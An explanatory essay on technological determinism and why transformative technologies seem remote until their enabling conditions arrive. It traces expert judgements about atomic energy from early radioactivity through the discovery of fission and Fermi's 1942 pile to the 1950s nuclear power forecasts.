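# Technological determinism and why transformative technologies seem remote until their enabling conditions arrive

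## What technological determinism claims and what makes a technology seem plausible

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops in its own order and strongly shapes the society that uses it. These claims bear on how to judge a technology that does not exist yet. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), an account in *Nature* signed A. F., the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in September 1933 that hopes of power from transmuting atoms were "moonshine". Nine years later, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago sustained a nuclear chain reaction.

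Few people knew more about nuclei than Rutherford, so ignorance of his field cannot explain his mistaken forecast. He may have reasoned badly from what he knew, or he may have reasoned well but lacked something that nobody had in 1933 and that became available before 1942. If the second explanation is commonly true, expert opinion about a technology mostly follows the arrival of the things the technology depends on, and a technology can look remote until shortly before it works.

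### Two claims under one name

The historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traced the modern argument to a remark by Karl Marx that paired the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. The remark combines the claim that the steam-mill could only have come after the hand-mill with the claim that each kind of mill brings a particular social order with it.

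People who use the word "determinism" often mean only the claim about society. Brian Martin, reviewing Smith's volume, collected five definitions from its contributors. Four mention only that claim, while Michael L. Smith's adds that innovation follows an "inevitable" course. Another contributor, Bruce Bimber, distinguished three meanings of the term. Some writers mean that norms such as efficiency have become detached from political and ethical values. Some mean that technology causes social practice in a law-like way, which Bimber called the nomological reading. Others mean only that nobody can foresee a technology's effects. Bimber argued that only the nomological reading is both technological and deterministic, and Martin remarked that it is hard to find a historian of technology who holds it.

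One question is whether a technology will arrive and which others must come first. If technologies come in an order, a well-informed person should consider a technology remote while its predecessors are missing. How a technology affects society is a separate question, and someone can accept that inventions come in an order while doubting that machines determine how people live.

### Heilbroner's case for a fixed order

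*Do Machines Make History?* (1967), a short article by the economist Robert Heilbroner, is the classic defence of the sequence claim. He argued that societies which want a technology of production must follow "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, they cannot build hydroelectric plants before they have mastered the steam-mill, or develop nuclear power before they have experience with electricity. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, so he offered three pieces of suggestive evidence.

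Heilbroner began with multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. Such coincidences would be rare if inventors drew ideas at random from everything possible. They are common, which suggests that inventors work along a shared frontier of knowledge. Heilbroner conceded that "simultaneous" is an impressionistic word. He also relied on clustering, quoting the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting. These counts suggest that a function becomes achievable in a certain period, but also that there are many ways to achieve it, which is awkward for a strict determinist.

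Heilbroner next points to the absence of technological leaps. Nobody ran experiments in electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700, and most advances look like small steps from what people already had. His qualification that advances look incremental "particularly in retrospect" weakens this argument a little, because a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find the steps that led to it.

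Heilbroner's remaining evidence was that technology is predictable. He suggested that many scientists would be willing to describe in general terms what technology could do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. This is the weakest of his three pieces of evidence, because scientists can be willing to predict and still be wrong, and his own footnote points to a catalogue of "chastening mistakes". He allowed for surprises and did not claim that anyone could draw up a timetable. Even someone who knew the order of inventions, and was certain that electricity must precede nuclear power, might have no idea whether the interval would be forty years or four hundred.

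Heilbroner explained this evidence with two constraints, which are the stronger part of the article because they give a reason for technologies to develop in a particular order. The first is that an age's stock of knowledge limits the machines it can build. The second, which he called material competence, is that the age must also be able to make the parts. A steam engine requires some knowledge of how steam expands, but it also requires large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, which is why James Watt and Matthew Boulton had such trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder. Material competence includes the skill to make a single machine, which he illustrated with Charles Babbage's calculator, a machine "born too soon", but it also requires many industries to be able to change their own products to suit the new one. He borrowed the phrase "technological congruence" for this, and added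 that congruence depends on specialised industries, which depend in turn on a slow accumulation of capital.

Heilbroner said he had nothing like a proof of his argument, and warned that reasoning about sequences makes it easy to mistake whatever came earlier for a cause. He granted that if knowledge limits which technologies are possible, one can still ask whether knowledge itself grows in a fixed order, which he called "very uncertain". Social conditions also influence the direction of technological advance. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive.

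Heilbroner was even more cautious about the claim that technology determines society. He thought a technology requires a certain labour force and a certain hierarchy at work, so that steam power brings factories, fixed hours and managers. But the Soviet Union had a similar technical base without capitalists, so he recommended what William James had called "soft determinism", in which machines influence social relations without determining them. Martin reports that Heilbroner retreated further in a later chapter for Smith's volume, where he argued that technology and society affect each other.

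### The constructivist objection, and the question of scale

Sociologists who study inventions closely object that the single line of development is an illusion. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) made this case with the bicycle in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. Makers in the 1880s offered a range of rival designs, among them the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885), and some of these sold. Lawson's Bicyclette, which the usual history counts as a step toward the modern bicycle, failed commercially. That history runs in a line from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the low bicycle with a chain, and treats everything else as a curiosity. On this view, the line is a "retrospective distortion".

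According to Pinch and Bijker, the choice among designs depended on social groups, each of which saw a different object in the same machine. A feature counts as a problem only if it is a problem for some group. Young athletic riders, women (whom convention discouraged from mounting a high-wheeler at all) and the people who threw stones at cyclists had different problems. The air-filled tyre shows how a group's reasons can decide a design. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a university teaching page, John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, but adopted the tyre because it made them faster. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, state the general principle that technical facts leave several designs open, so whatever design emerges could have been different.

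The objection counts against the idea that designs appear in a fixed order, but less against the idea that functions do. The history of the penny-farthing does not suggest that riders could have had a cheap, light bicycle with air-filled tyres before anyone could make light metal tubing and rubber in quantity. It is a reason for forecasters to be careful, because they tend to picture one particular machine and judge the whole technology by whether that machine looks feasible.

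Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, tried to give both camps their due. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in 2025, when he directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he described "technological determinism" as a critic's term, a label that scholars pin on opponents and seldom accept for themselves, and he separated several views that it lumps together:

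- Technology has a logic of its own that people serve. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" in this spirit, and Jacques Ellul of *la technique*.
- People build their politics into things, a view Dafoe calls technological politics. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- Large systems gather momentum. Once a city has spread out to suit cars, a dense centre for pedestrians is hard to recover.
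- Inventions have consequences that nobody intended, and these push history about more than anyone's plans do.

Only the view that technology has its own logic implies much about the order in which inventions appear. Other versions of technological determinism concern what happens once a technology exists.

Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to depend on the scale at which they work. Those who reconstruct meetings and workshops find choices, accidents and dead ends. Those who compare centuries find regularities, such as rising speeds, taller buildings and tools appearing in roughly the same order. He compared the dispute to one among people who study waves. Some explain waves by wind and others by thrown stones, and both groups dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague is right about the tides but cannot explain how the Moon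 causes them. Similarly, claims about choice may hold at small scales and claims about patterns at large ones without refuting each other.

Technological determinism needs a mechanism, and Dafoe proposes military and economic competition. A group can ignore a useful technology for as long as its rivals do, but once one rival gains an advantage from it, the rest must adopt it or lose resources to those who have. His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa rulers, who by his account gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns for roughly two centuries. Then Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon in 1853, and within decades Japan had industrialised. Dafoe admits that cases are rarely so clean, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an island could hold out in a way that a country on the open steppe could not. Competition also explains why steamships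 spread once they existed better than it explains why they were invented after sailing ships and before nuclear submarines.

Dafoe makes a different argument about the timing of inventions. He cites neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples. The main ideas existed long before they had much effect, but computing cost too much for them to succeed much earlier. He thinks they could not have come much later either, because once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can try the idea and somebody will. On this account, a technology first succeeds within a window that opens when the last missing requirement is met and closes as more people become able to make the attempt. The opening is nearly a matter of logic, but the claim that the window closes depends on a guess about how many people will look and whether they will recognise what they find.

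### Enabling conditions

An enabling condition is something a technology cannot work or spread without. Heilbroner's two constraints are both enabling conditions, and so are several factors he classed as social influences. Enabling conditions can be sorted into five kinds, each illustrated here with a household example.

- A discovery. No doctor could photograph a broken bone through the skin until physicists had found X-rays, and no amount of skill with ordinary cameras would have helped.
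- Engineering skill. Anyone can grasp how a ballpoint pen works, but the ball must fit its socket closely enough that ink passes and does not leak.
- Cost. Solar cells powered satellites for decades before they were cheap enough for ordinary roofs.
- Complementary technologies. A refrigerator is a cupboard until the house has an electricity supply.
- Permission. A new medicine may work perfectly well and stay off the pharmacy's shelves until a regulator approves it. Custom can withhold permission as firmly as law, as women who wanted to ride a high-wheeler found.

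These kinds of enabling condition overlap, since better engineering lowers cost and regulators' demands raise it. Cost is also relative to the alternatives. Heilbroner observed that few people buy labour-saving machinery where labour is cheap, and that slavery seems to have discouraged the use of machines generally. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they behave differently over time. A published discovery is available to anyone who can read it, while skill and complementary industries take years to build up and are tied to particular places. Governments can grant or withdraw permission quickly.

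### Four questions inside one word

A plausibility judgement is a stated view of whether, or how soon, a technology will work or matter. The word "plausible" covers at least four questions: whether the technology is physically possible, whether anyone can build it, whether it will be profitable, and when it will arrive.

Hero of Alexandria's steam engine, which Heilbroner discusses, shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Hero described a device turned by steam, probably in the first century AD, so the physical possibility was established early. The device could be built as a toy, but not as an engine that did useful work, because no one could make large, accurate cylinders. Even if someone had built such an engine, labour was so cheap that there would have been little reason to buy it. Useful steam engines arrived some sixteen centuries later. A contemporary who dismissed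 steam power would have been wrong about the physics, but right about the timing and what workshops could make, and probably right about the economics.

Much confusion about old predictions comes from judging an answer to one of these questions as if it answered another. When an engineer says that a machine will never be profitable, people often quote the remark as if it meant that the machine was impossible. Conversely, when a physicist shows that a machine is physically possible, enthusiasts take this to mean that it will be built.

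The question of "when" is the hardest, because it takes in all the conditions at once, together with how many people are working on them and how much money they have. How hard it is depends a good deal on what stands in the way. Some obstacles are measurable gaps: their size can be stated in numbers and tracked, as with a cost, an efficiency or an amount of computing power. Suppose a solar panel costs $P$, households will buy at $Q$, and the price halves every $T$ years. The wait is then

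$$t = T \log_2 (P/Q).$$

If a panel is sixteen times too expensive and its price halves every five years, it should become affordable in twenty years. The forecast may fail because the price stops falling or because $Q$ was a bad guess, but a critic can see which figure to dispute. Dafoe cites Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a trend regular enough to forecast years ahead.

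Other obstacles are missing discoveries, which only an unknown phenomenon or method could remove. No trend shows how far away such a discovery is, because nobody knows what to measure. Before X-rays were discovered, a doctor who wanted to look inside a living body could not have said that the goal was ten years away or ten times too expensive. A missing discovery might come next year, in a century or never, and the available evidence may look the same in all three cases. The fact that there is no known way to do something is therefore a poor basis for predicting when it will become possible.

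In practice, people confuse obstacles that falling costs will remove with obstacles that require a new discovery. They may see costs falling steadily and expect a technology to arrive soon, when it also needs a new principle. Or they may say that a field needs a conceptual breakthrough when it only needs cheaper parts. If Dafoe is right about neural networks, those who dismissed them while computing was expensive may have made the second mistake.

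Hindsight bias and selection effects make past judgements hard to assess fairly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It makes the development of the modern bicycle look more direct than it was. A selection effect arises when examples are chosen because they are memorable. Rutherford's remark is famous because of the chain reaction in Chicago, while scientists who dismissed ideas that then came to nothing seldom appear in collections of bad predictions.

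## Atomic energy before and after the discovery of fission, 1903–1942

Physicists knew that atoms held an enormous store of energy about forty years before anyone could release it in quantity. In 1902 Frederick Soddy, a chemist working with Rutherford in Montreal, noted how much energy radioactive substances give off and wondered whether it explained the sun's heat. A year later Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. Newspapers reporting the result told readers that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world.

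Over the next four decades, people argued mainly about whether anyone could extract atomic energy, and rarely about whether it existed. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected what scientists and newspapers said up to 1939, and found that opinion swung between optimism and pessimism several times, with little sign of converging.

### Hopes and denials, 1903–1932

Soddy was among the most hopeful, and also among the first to warn the public. In 1903 he described the Earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only need a detonator. But he soon pointed out that the break-up of one radioactive atom did nothing to the next, whereas each molecule that breaks up in a chemical explosive helps to set off its neighbours. Rutherford wrote in his 1904 textbook that a little matter would yield a great deal of energy if anyone could control how fast the radioactive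 elements decay. Ten years later he told the US National Academy of Sciences that attempts to change the rate had failed, and that the kind of control H. G. Wells had imagined in a recent novel about atomic bombs did not look promising.

The chemist William Ramsay hoped in 1911 for "some form of catalyser" that would speed up the decay of ordinary elements. This is an example of a missing discovery, because Ramsay could describe what the catalyser would do but did not know what it was or whether it existed.

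After the First World War, the evidence that atomic energy existed became much stronger. Francis Aston's mass spectrometer gave accurate weights for atoms, and physicists could use Einstein's $E = mc^2$ to calculate the energy equivalent to any difference in weight. Four hydrogen atoms weigh $4 \times 1.008 = 4.032$ units and one helium atom weighs about 4, so fusing the hydrogen into helium would convert roughly 0.8 per cent of its mass into energy. Aston told the British Association in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could take the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed, but neither he nor anyone else had a method for releasing the energy.

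Because no one knew of a method for releasing atomic energy, guesses about when it would arrive varied widely. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that it might come soon or take a century, but that it was inevitable. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected it, but only after people had travelled to the Moon.

Robert Millikan, the physicist who led Caltech, thought atomic energy would never amount to much. Aston's measurements supported him by showing that most common elements were already close to their most stable state. Only the heavy, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and they made up less than one per cent of all matter. Millikan added that the Creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". Badash and colleagues point out that he ignored fusion, and that one per cent of the Earth's crust is still a great deal of material.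 But his premise was sound, and in retrospect it pointed towards uranium.

Hopes rose again in 1932, when Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge announced two results within months of each other. James Chadwick identified the neutron, an uncharged particle about as heavy as a proton. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two, the first time anyone had broken up a nucleus with a machine. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, the British newspaper *Reynolds's* reported that the world's supply of electrical power might multiply 160 times. In January 1933, after a talk by the president of MIT, an American headline described science as "now ready to harness vast force".

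### Rutherford's arithmetic

Rutherford was answering stories like these when he used the word "moonshine" in September 1933. In the sentence that Badash and colleagues quote from American newspapers, he applied the word to anyone who claimed that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Popular retellings usually drop this condition. In the London *Times* version, which appears on the quotation website Today in Science History, he dismisses anyone who expects power from transforming atoms.

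It is unclear how much Rutherford meant to rule out, because the reports differ. In Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors cite a biography in which Rutherford calls commercial control of atomic energy "not likely ever". But he had taken the subject seriously. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* notes that he feared this energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he took a senior defence official aside to suggest that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country.

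A lecture that Rutherford published in January 1936 is better evidence of his views than any reporter's notes, because it contains his reasoning. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electron volts, or 17 MeV. (One MeV is the energy a proton gains in crossing a million volts.) This is far more than the proton brought with it. But only about one proton in $10^8$ hits a nucleus in the right way, and the accelerator has to pay for all of them. If each proton costs 1 MeV, an illustrative figure that ignores the machine's own losses, then

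$$\frac{\text{energy spent}}{\text{energy released}} = \frac{10^8 \times 1\ \text{MeV}}{17\ \text{MeV}} \approx 6 \times 10^6.$$

The experiment uses about six million times as much energy as the reaction releases. Breaking even would require roughly one proton in seventeen to react.

This looks like a measurable gap, and some physicists treated it as one. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, answered Rutherford in 1933 by calling the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and promising to improve the hit rate. Faster protons do hit more often, as Rutherford acknowledged, but they also take more energy to accelerate, and nobody had grounds to expect a six-millionfold improvement from better accelerators. If Lawrence's programme had been the only way forward, Rutherford's pessimism would probably look sensible today.

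Rutherford saw one other possibility in the neutron, which has no charge and so is not repelled by the nucleus. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons were especially effective at causing transformations. In his 1936 lecture, Rutherford said that this "opens up new possibilities" if someone could produce slow neutrons in quantity without spending much energy. He had identified what was missing fairly exactly, but he died in 1937, before anyone found it.

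Other leading physicists also disagreed with one another. In December 1934 a Pittsburgh newspaper reported that Einstein considered the effort fruitless. He compared it to shooting birds in the dark where there are few birds, which is Rutherford's objection about hit rates. Rudolf Peierls later recalled the Soviet theorist Lev Landau saying in 1934 that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a reaction that started with one neutron and released more would solve the problem. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted in his 1935 Nobel speech that scientists would learn to set off nuclear chain reactions. In January 1936 Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected theorist of the nucleus, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

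Bohr's remark suggests that a field's experts do not always grow more hopeful as they approach success. Every reaction known at the time knocked an electron, a proton or at most an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) out of its target, and Badash and colleagues observe that all the optimistic claims relied on making these reactions more efficient. Physicists grew less hopeful because the more thoroughly they studied these reactions, the clearer it became that greater efficiency would not be enough. Their work gave them good evidence about the known reactions but almost none about fission, which nobody had noticed yet.

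### Szilard's chain reaction without a fuel

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and was irritated by it. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he imagined an element that would absorb one neutron and emit two. In a large enough mass of it, the reaction would sustain itself. His friend Edward Teller explained the arithmetic in an interview for Web of Stories. One neutron yields two, those two yield four, and there are about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of a heavy element such as uranium.

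Rutherford's calculation does not apply to a chain reaction. An accelerator uses energy to propel every projectile, but in a chain reaction the nuclei themselves release the projectiles, so the energy needed to produce the first one no longer matters.

Szilard recorded this memory more than twenty-five years later, and the order of events is uncertain. Badash and colleagues report that he visited Rutherford after the speech to propose a different chain reaction, in which alpha particles would knock out protons and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. As in every other scheme with charged particles, far too few of them would have hit a nucleus. Szilard told Teller that Rutherford threw him out of his office. Szilard may have turned to neutrons only after that visit.

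Szilard began to file patent applications in March 1934, and he assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. That patent is much more confused than popular accounts suggest, since they tend to interpret this period in light of the later bomb. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, describes him waiting at the traffic lights and picturing nuclei that split into smaller parts, then seeing the path to nuclear weapons as he stepped into the road.

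Its main example is a chain that alternates between two kinds of neutron. A carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron, a particle that nobody had observed, and emits a single one. A beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and emits a double one, which goes back to the carbon. Even if this worked, each reaction would lead to only one more, so the chain would never grow. The final text of 1935 goes further and wrongly calls it essential that two kinds of neutron take part.

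The patent also describes a branching chain, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two. Multiplying neutrons this way is the right pattern for a chain reaction, but each reaction with beryllium consumes about 1.7 MeV instead of releasing energy. Szilard then described how a heat exchanger and a turbine would draw power from the device, though he knew of no material that would make it run.

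A reader in 1934 could reasonably have put Szilard's proposal aside. It depended on undiscovered particles and an unidentified fuel, and there was no evidence that any element behaved as he needed. When Szilard asked the physicist Patrick Blackett about testing a large mass of beryllium, which was very expensive, Blackett told him he would have no luck in England "with such fantastic ideas".

This judgement may be too hard on Szilard. His colleagues had not read the secret patent, so its mistakes cannot explain their lack of enthusiasm. Many of them doubted that atomic energy could be obtained at all. His error about beryllium came from a published value for the mass of helium that the physicist Hans Bethe later showed to be wrong. Some of the odd particles are in the patent because patent lawyers advise inventors to draft broadly. The patent contains the idea of a critical size, above which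 the device would explode, and one of the 1934 applications named uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain a chain reaction.

These points show that Szilard was a better physicist than the patent makes him look, but his argument in 1934 was still weak. He picked out uranium and thorium because they emit alpha particles, but many elements that do so are useless in a chain reaction. Almost any bold speculation will look prophetic if one counts only the passages that turned out to be right. Szilard and Landau were both right that atomic energy would be practical if a certain kind of reaction existed, but neither had much reason to think it did.

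Szilard himself eventually gave up. His experiments on indium, his last promising candidate, showed nothing unusual, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. By then, two chemists in Berlin had found the reaction he wanted but had not yet published it.

### How fission came to light

Physicists split uranium for years without realising it. From 1934 Fermi's group bombarded one element after another with neutrons, and uranium produced a confusing mixture of radioactive substances. Fermi and most others supposed that uranium was turning into new, heavier elements. Over the next few years, laboratories in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen of these substances, and assigned ten of them to elements beyond uranium. In fact most of them were fragments of uranium nuclei. The German chemist Ida Noddack was one of the few people who suspected this.

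Fermi came close to seeing fission fragments. According to the Nuclear Museum, he once bombarded uranium inside a Geiger counter, where the fragments would have been unmistakable. But Fermi, a careful experimenter, had covered the sample with a thin sheet to block the ordinary alpha particles, and the sheet blocked the fragments too. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer bombarded thorium and saw the fragments but did not recognise them.

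All the equipment was in place, so physicists could easily have discovered fission several years earlier, and Bohr could have known about it when he spoke in 1936. An observer that year could not have predicted from anything people were measuring, such as the voltage of accelerators or the hit rate of protons, that the obstacle would be gone in about three years.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, tried to separate what they took to be radium from irradiated uranium. They used barium as a carrier, a standard technique, because barium and radium are chemically alike. The radioactivity stayed with the barium. As chemists, they had to conclude that the radioactive substance was itself barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium. But they called this a drastic step against "all previous experience in nuclear physics" and acknowledged that a series of coincidences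 might have misled them.

Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped from Germany to Sweden. At Christmas she discussed the letter with her nephew Otto Frisch, who was sceptical at first. In a recollection quoted by Anderson, a physicist who worked with Fermi, Frisch describes how they gradually came to picture the nucleus as a drop of liquid, rather than something being chipped or cracked. An extra neutron makes the drop wobble and stretch, and the positive charges at its two ends push each other apart until it breaks at the waist. They calculated that the pieces would fly apart with about 200 MeV of energy. Frisch confirmed the large pulses of energy by experiment on 13 January 1939. When he told Bohr about the idea, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

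Fission's 200 MeV attracted the headlines, but that energy alone would not have made it a useful source of power. At the hit rate in Rutherford's lecture, a reaction that released 200 MeV instead of 17 would still have returned only one part in half a million of the energy used. In February 1939 *Science News Letter* still reasoned this way, reporting that producing the neutrons took more energy than the fissions released. To produce more energy than it used, fission also had to release neutrons that could cause further fissions.

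### Ten per cent

Opinion among nuclear physicists shifted within days. Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery of fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939. John Dunning's group at Columbia University had detected the energy pulses the night before, and Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read the news during a haircut and left before it was finished. Robert Oppenheimer gave Alvarez a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later Oppenheimer saw the pulses on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that neutrons should come out too. He was soon talking about power and bombs. Lawrence wrote to colleagues that useful nuclear energy might not be so distant after all.

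Not everyone drew the same conclusion from the discovery of fission. Physicists at Caltech heard the news from Oppenheimer and carried on with their work on light elements. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction to Frisch, he replied in effect that uranium ore deposits would not exist if one were possible. Rutherford had made a similar argument in 1922, when he told a friend that if atoms could disintegrate in that way, those of a planet as old as the Earth would already have done so. The argument is weaker than it sounds because people can purify and arrange materials in ways that do not occur in the ground.

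Szilard reacted fastest. He cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter of withdrawal, and around the beginning of February he tried to persuade Fermi to keep any work on chain reactions secret. Fermi replied, through the physicist Isidor Rabi, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

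The story of Szilard's dispute with Fermi comes from Szilard himself, who told it some two decades later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, leaves out the discovery of fission and tells the story as though Szilard had taken his 1933 idea to Rabi and Fermi. It concludes that Fermi's intuitions were a poor guide and asks what physical argument he could have had.

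Fermi's estimate of ten per cent would have been generous in 1933. By February 1939 he knew about fission, but he was still guessing, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons it released, if any. Szilard's account gives no reasons for the figure, which may have been too low, since Szilard and Oppenheimer both immediately thought neutrons were likely. But the fact that the event happened does not show that a one-in-ten estimate was bad. Rabi disputed what to do about the estimate, not the estimate itself. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

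### Counting neutrons

Uncertainty about whether fission released neutrons lasted only a few weeks. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium to make a neutron source, and ran the experiment with Walter Zinn at Columbia on 3 March 1939. They detected neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's group found them independently, as did Joliot-Curie's in Paris. Early estimates ranged from about 2 to 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the correct average is about 2.5.

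This figure alone does not settle whether a chain reaction will run, because many of the neutrons go to waste. Some escape through the surface of the uranium. Impurities absorb others, and so does the uranium itself without splitting. Physicists combine all of this into the multiplication factor $k$, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If each fission releases $\nu$ neutrons and a fraction $f$ of them cause further fissions, then

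$$k = \nu f, \qquad N_n = N_0 k^n,$$

where $N_n$ is the number of neutrons after $n$ generations. With $\nu = 2.5$, at least 40 per cent of the neutrons must find another nucleus to split for $k$ to reach one.

The reaction behaves very differently when $k$ is just below one than when it is just above. If $k$ is 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to practically none after a thousand generations, and the material only amplifies whatever neutron source feeds it. If $k$ is 1.01, the same thousand neutrons become about 21 million. An operator who wants steady power therefore lets $k$ rise slightly above one until the reaction is strong enough, then holds it at exactly one. This is possible because a few of the neutrons emerge late, which gives the operator time to adjust the controls.

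The discovery of fission had supplied what was missing, and from the spring of 1939 physicists could measure how far they were from a chain reaction. They also knew several ways to close the gap. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, and purer materials absorb fewer. The gap was small by earlier standards. Rutherford's protons had fallen short by a factor of millions, whereas a chain reaction required saving a moderate share of the neutrons that fission already produced.

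### Why a bomb still seemed distant

Newspapers wrote about atomic bombs throughout 1939. Physicists discussed them too, but Badash and colleagues found that most thought a weapon would come too late for the approaching war and would probably be a project for the next generation.

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. In February 1939 Bohr argued that slow neutrons split only the lighter one, uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of the mixture. The other 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs slow neutrons without splitting. A bomb seemed to need nearly pure uranium-235, but the isotopes are chemically almost identical, and nobody knew how to separate more than minute amounts. That spring Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that making a bomb "would take the entire efforts of a country". Designers would also have to bring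 the pieces of uranium together fast enough that the reaction did not blow them apart too early.

Estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need were also discouraging, because they ran to tons. Szilard, who took the danger more seriously than almost anyone, wrote in March 1939 that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, and the letter he drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August describes one arriving in a port by boat. In Britain the government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, did not believe that anyone could make one. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, records that in January 1939 Szilard also expected nuclear power to cost too much.

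In April 1939, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and by summer the army had an office for nuclear research. American institutions moved slowly. The Navy offered $1,500 for research, and Union Carbide refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. After Roosevelt read Einstein's letter, the military provided $6,000.

In the spring of 1940, a calculation by Frisch and Peierls, both by then in Birmingham, did more than any new experiment to change the outlook for a bomb. They calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of pure uranium-235. Separating tons of the isotope had seemed absurd, but a rich country at war might attempt to separate a few kilograms. Their result revived the American programme and a British one that was close to being abandoned. Bohr had been nearly right about the effort required.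 The project eventually cost the United States about two billion dollars, which no one in 1939 could have expected a government to spend on an unproven weapon.

Fermi meanwhile worked with natural uranium, so he did not need to separate uranium-235. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting that isotope, so he placed the uranium among blocks of graphite, whose carbon atoms slow neutrons while absorbing few of them. Ordinary water, which had looked promising in 1939, absorbs too many. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles, first at Columbia and then in Chicago, using graphite and uranium purer than any that industry had supplied before. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, describes the final trial as a quantitative experiment in which Fermi chose every cautious step and every measurement. On 2 December 1942, under a Chicago grandstand, the team started a chain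 reaction, controlled it and shut it off, and those who knew of the result became more confident that no law of nature ruled out a bomb.

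## Nuclear power and fusion since 1945

The Chicago pile showed that people could start and stop a chain reaction, but it took more than another decade to supply towns with electricity from one. In 1955 the world had two power reactors with a combined capacity of 7 megawatts, according to figures that the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, published twenty years later. Many leading physicists had underestimated atomic energy before the discovery of fission, but after the war officials and engineers often overestimated it. They expected fission to dominate the electricity supply by the end of the century, and some expected controlled fusion by 1975.

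### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), said in a speech to science writers in New York that it was not too much to expect that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to regional famines and a much longer human lifespan.

The evidence suggests that Strauss was talking about fission, although defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that he meant fusion. He championed Project Sherwood, an AEC fusion programme that was secret, so he could not have mentioned it in public. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, explains that he searched Strauss's papers for evidence that he meant fusion and found none. The suggestions that staff sent Strauss for the speech concerned the existing reactor programme, and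 the speech itself dealt with fission. A few days later, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked him about "commercial power from atomic piles", and he repeated the prediction and said it might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect and stressed the word "very".

So Strauss meant fission, but his remark is poor evidence of what experts believed. He told the audience that he was speaking for himself, because a serious government body should not indulge in predictions. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, a June 1956 wire report, he also opposed a proposal in Congress for a large government reactor-building programme. Electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion", and the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating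 called it "a myth", because fuel is only a small part of a customer's bill.

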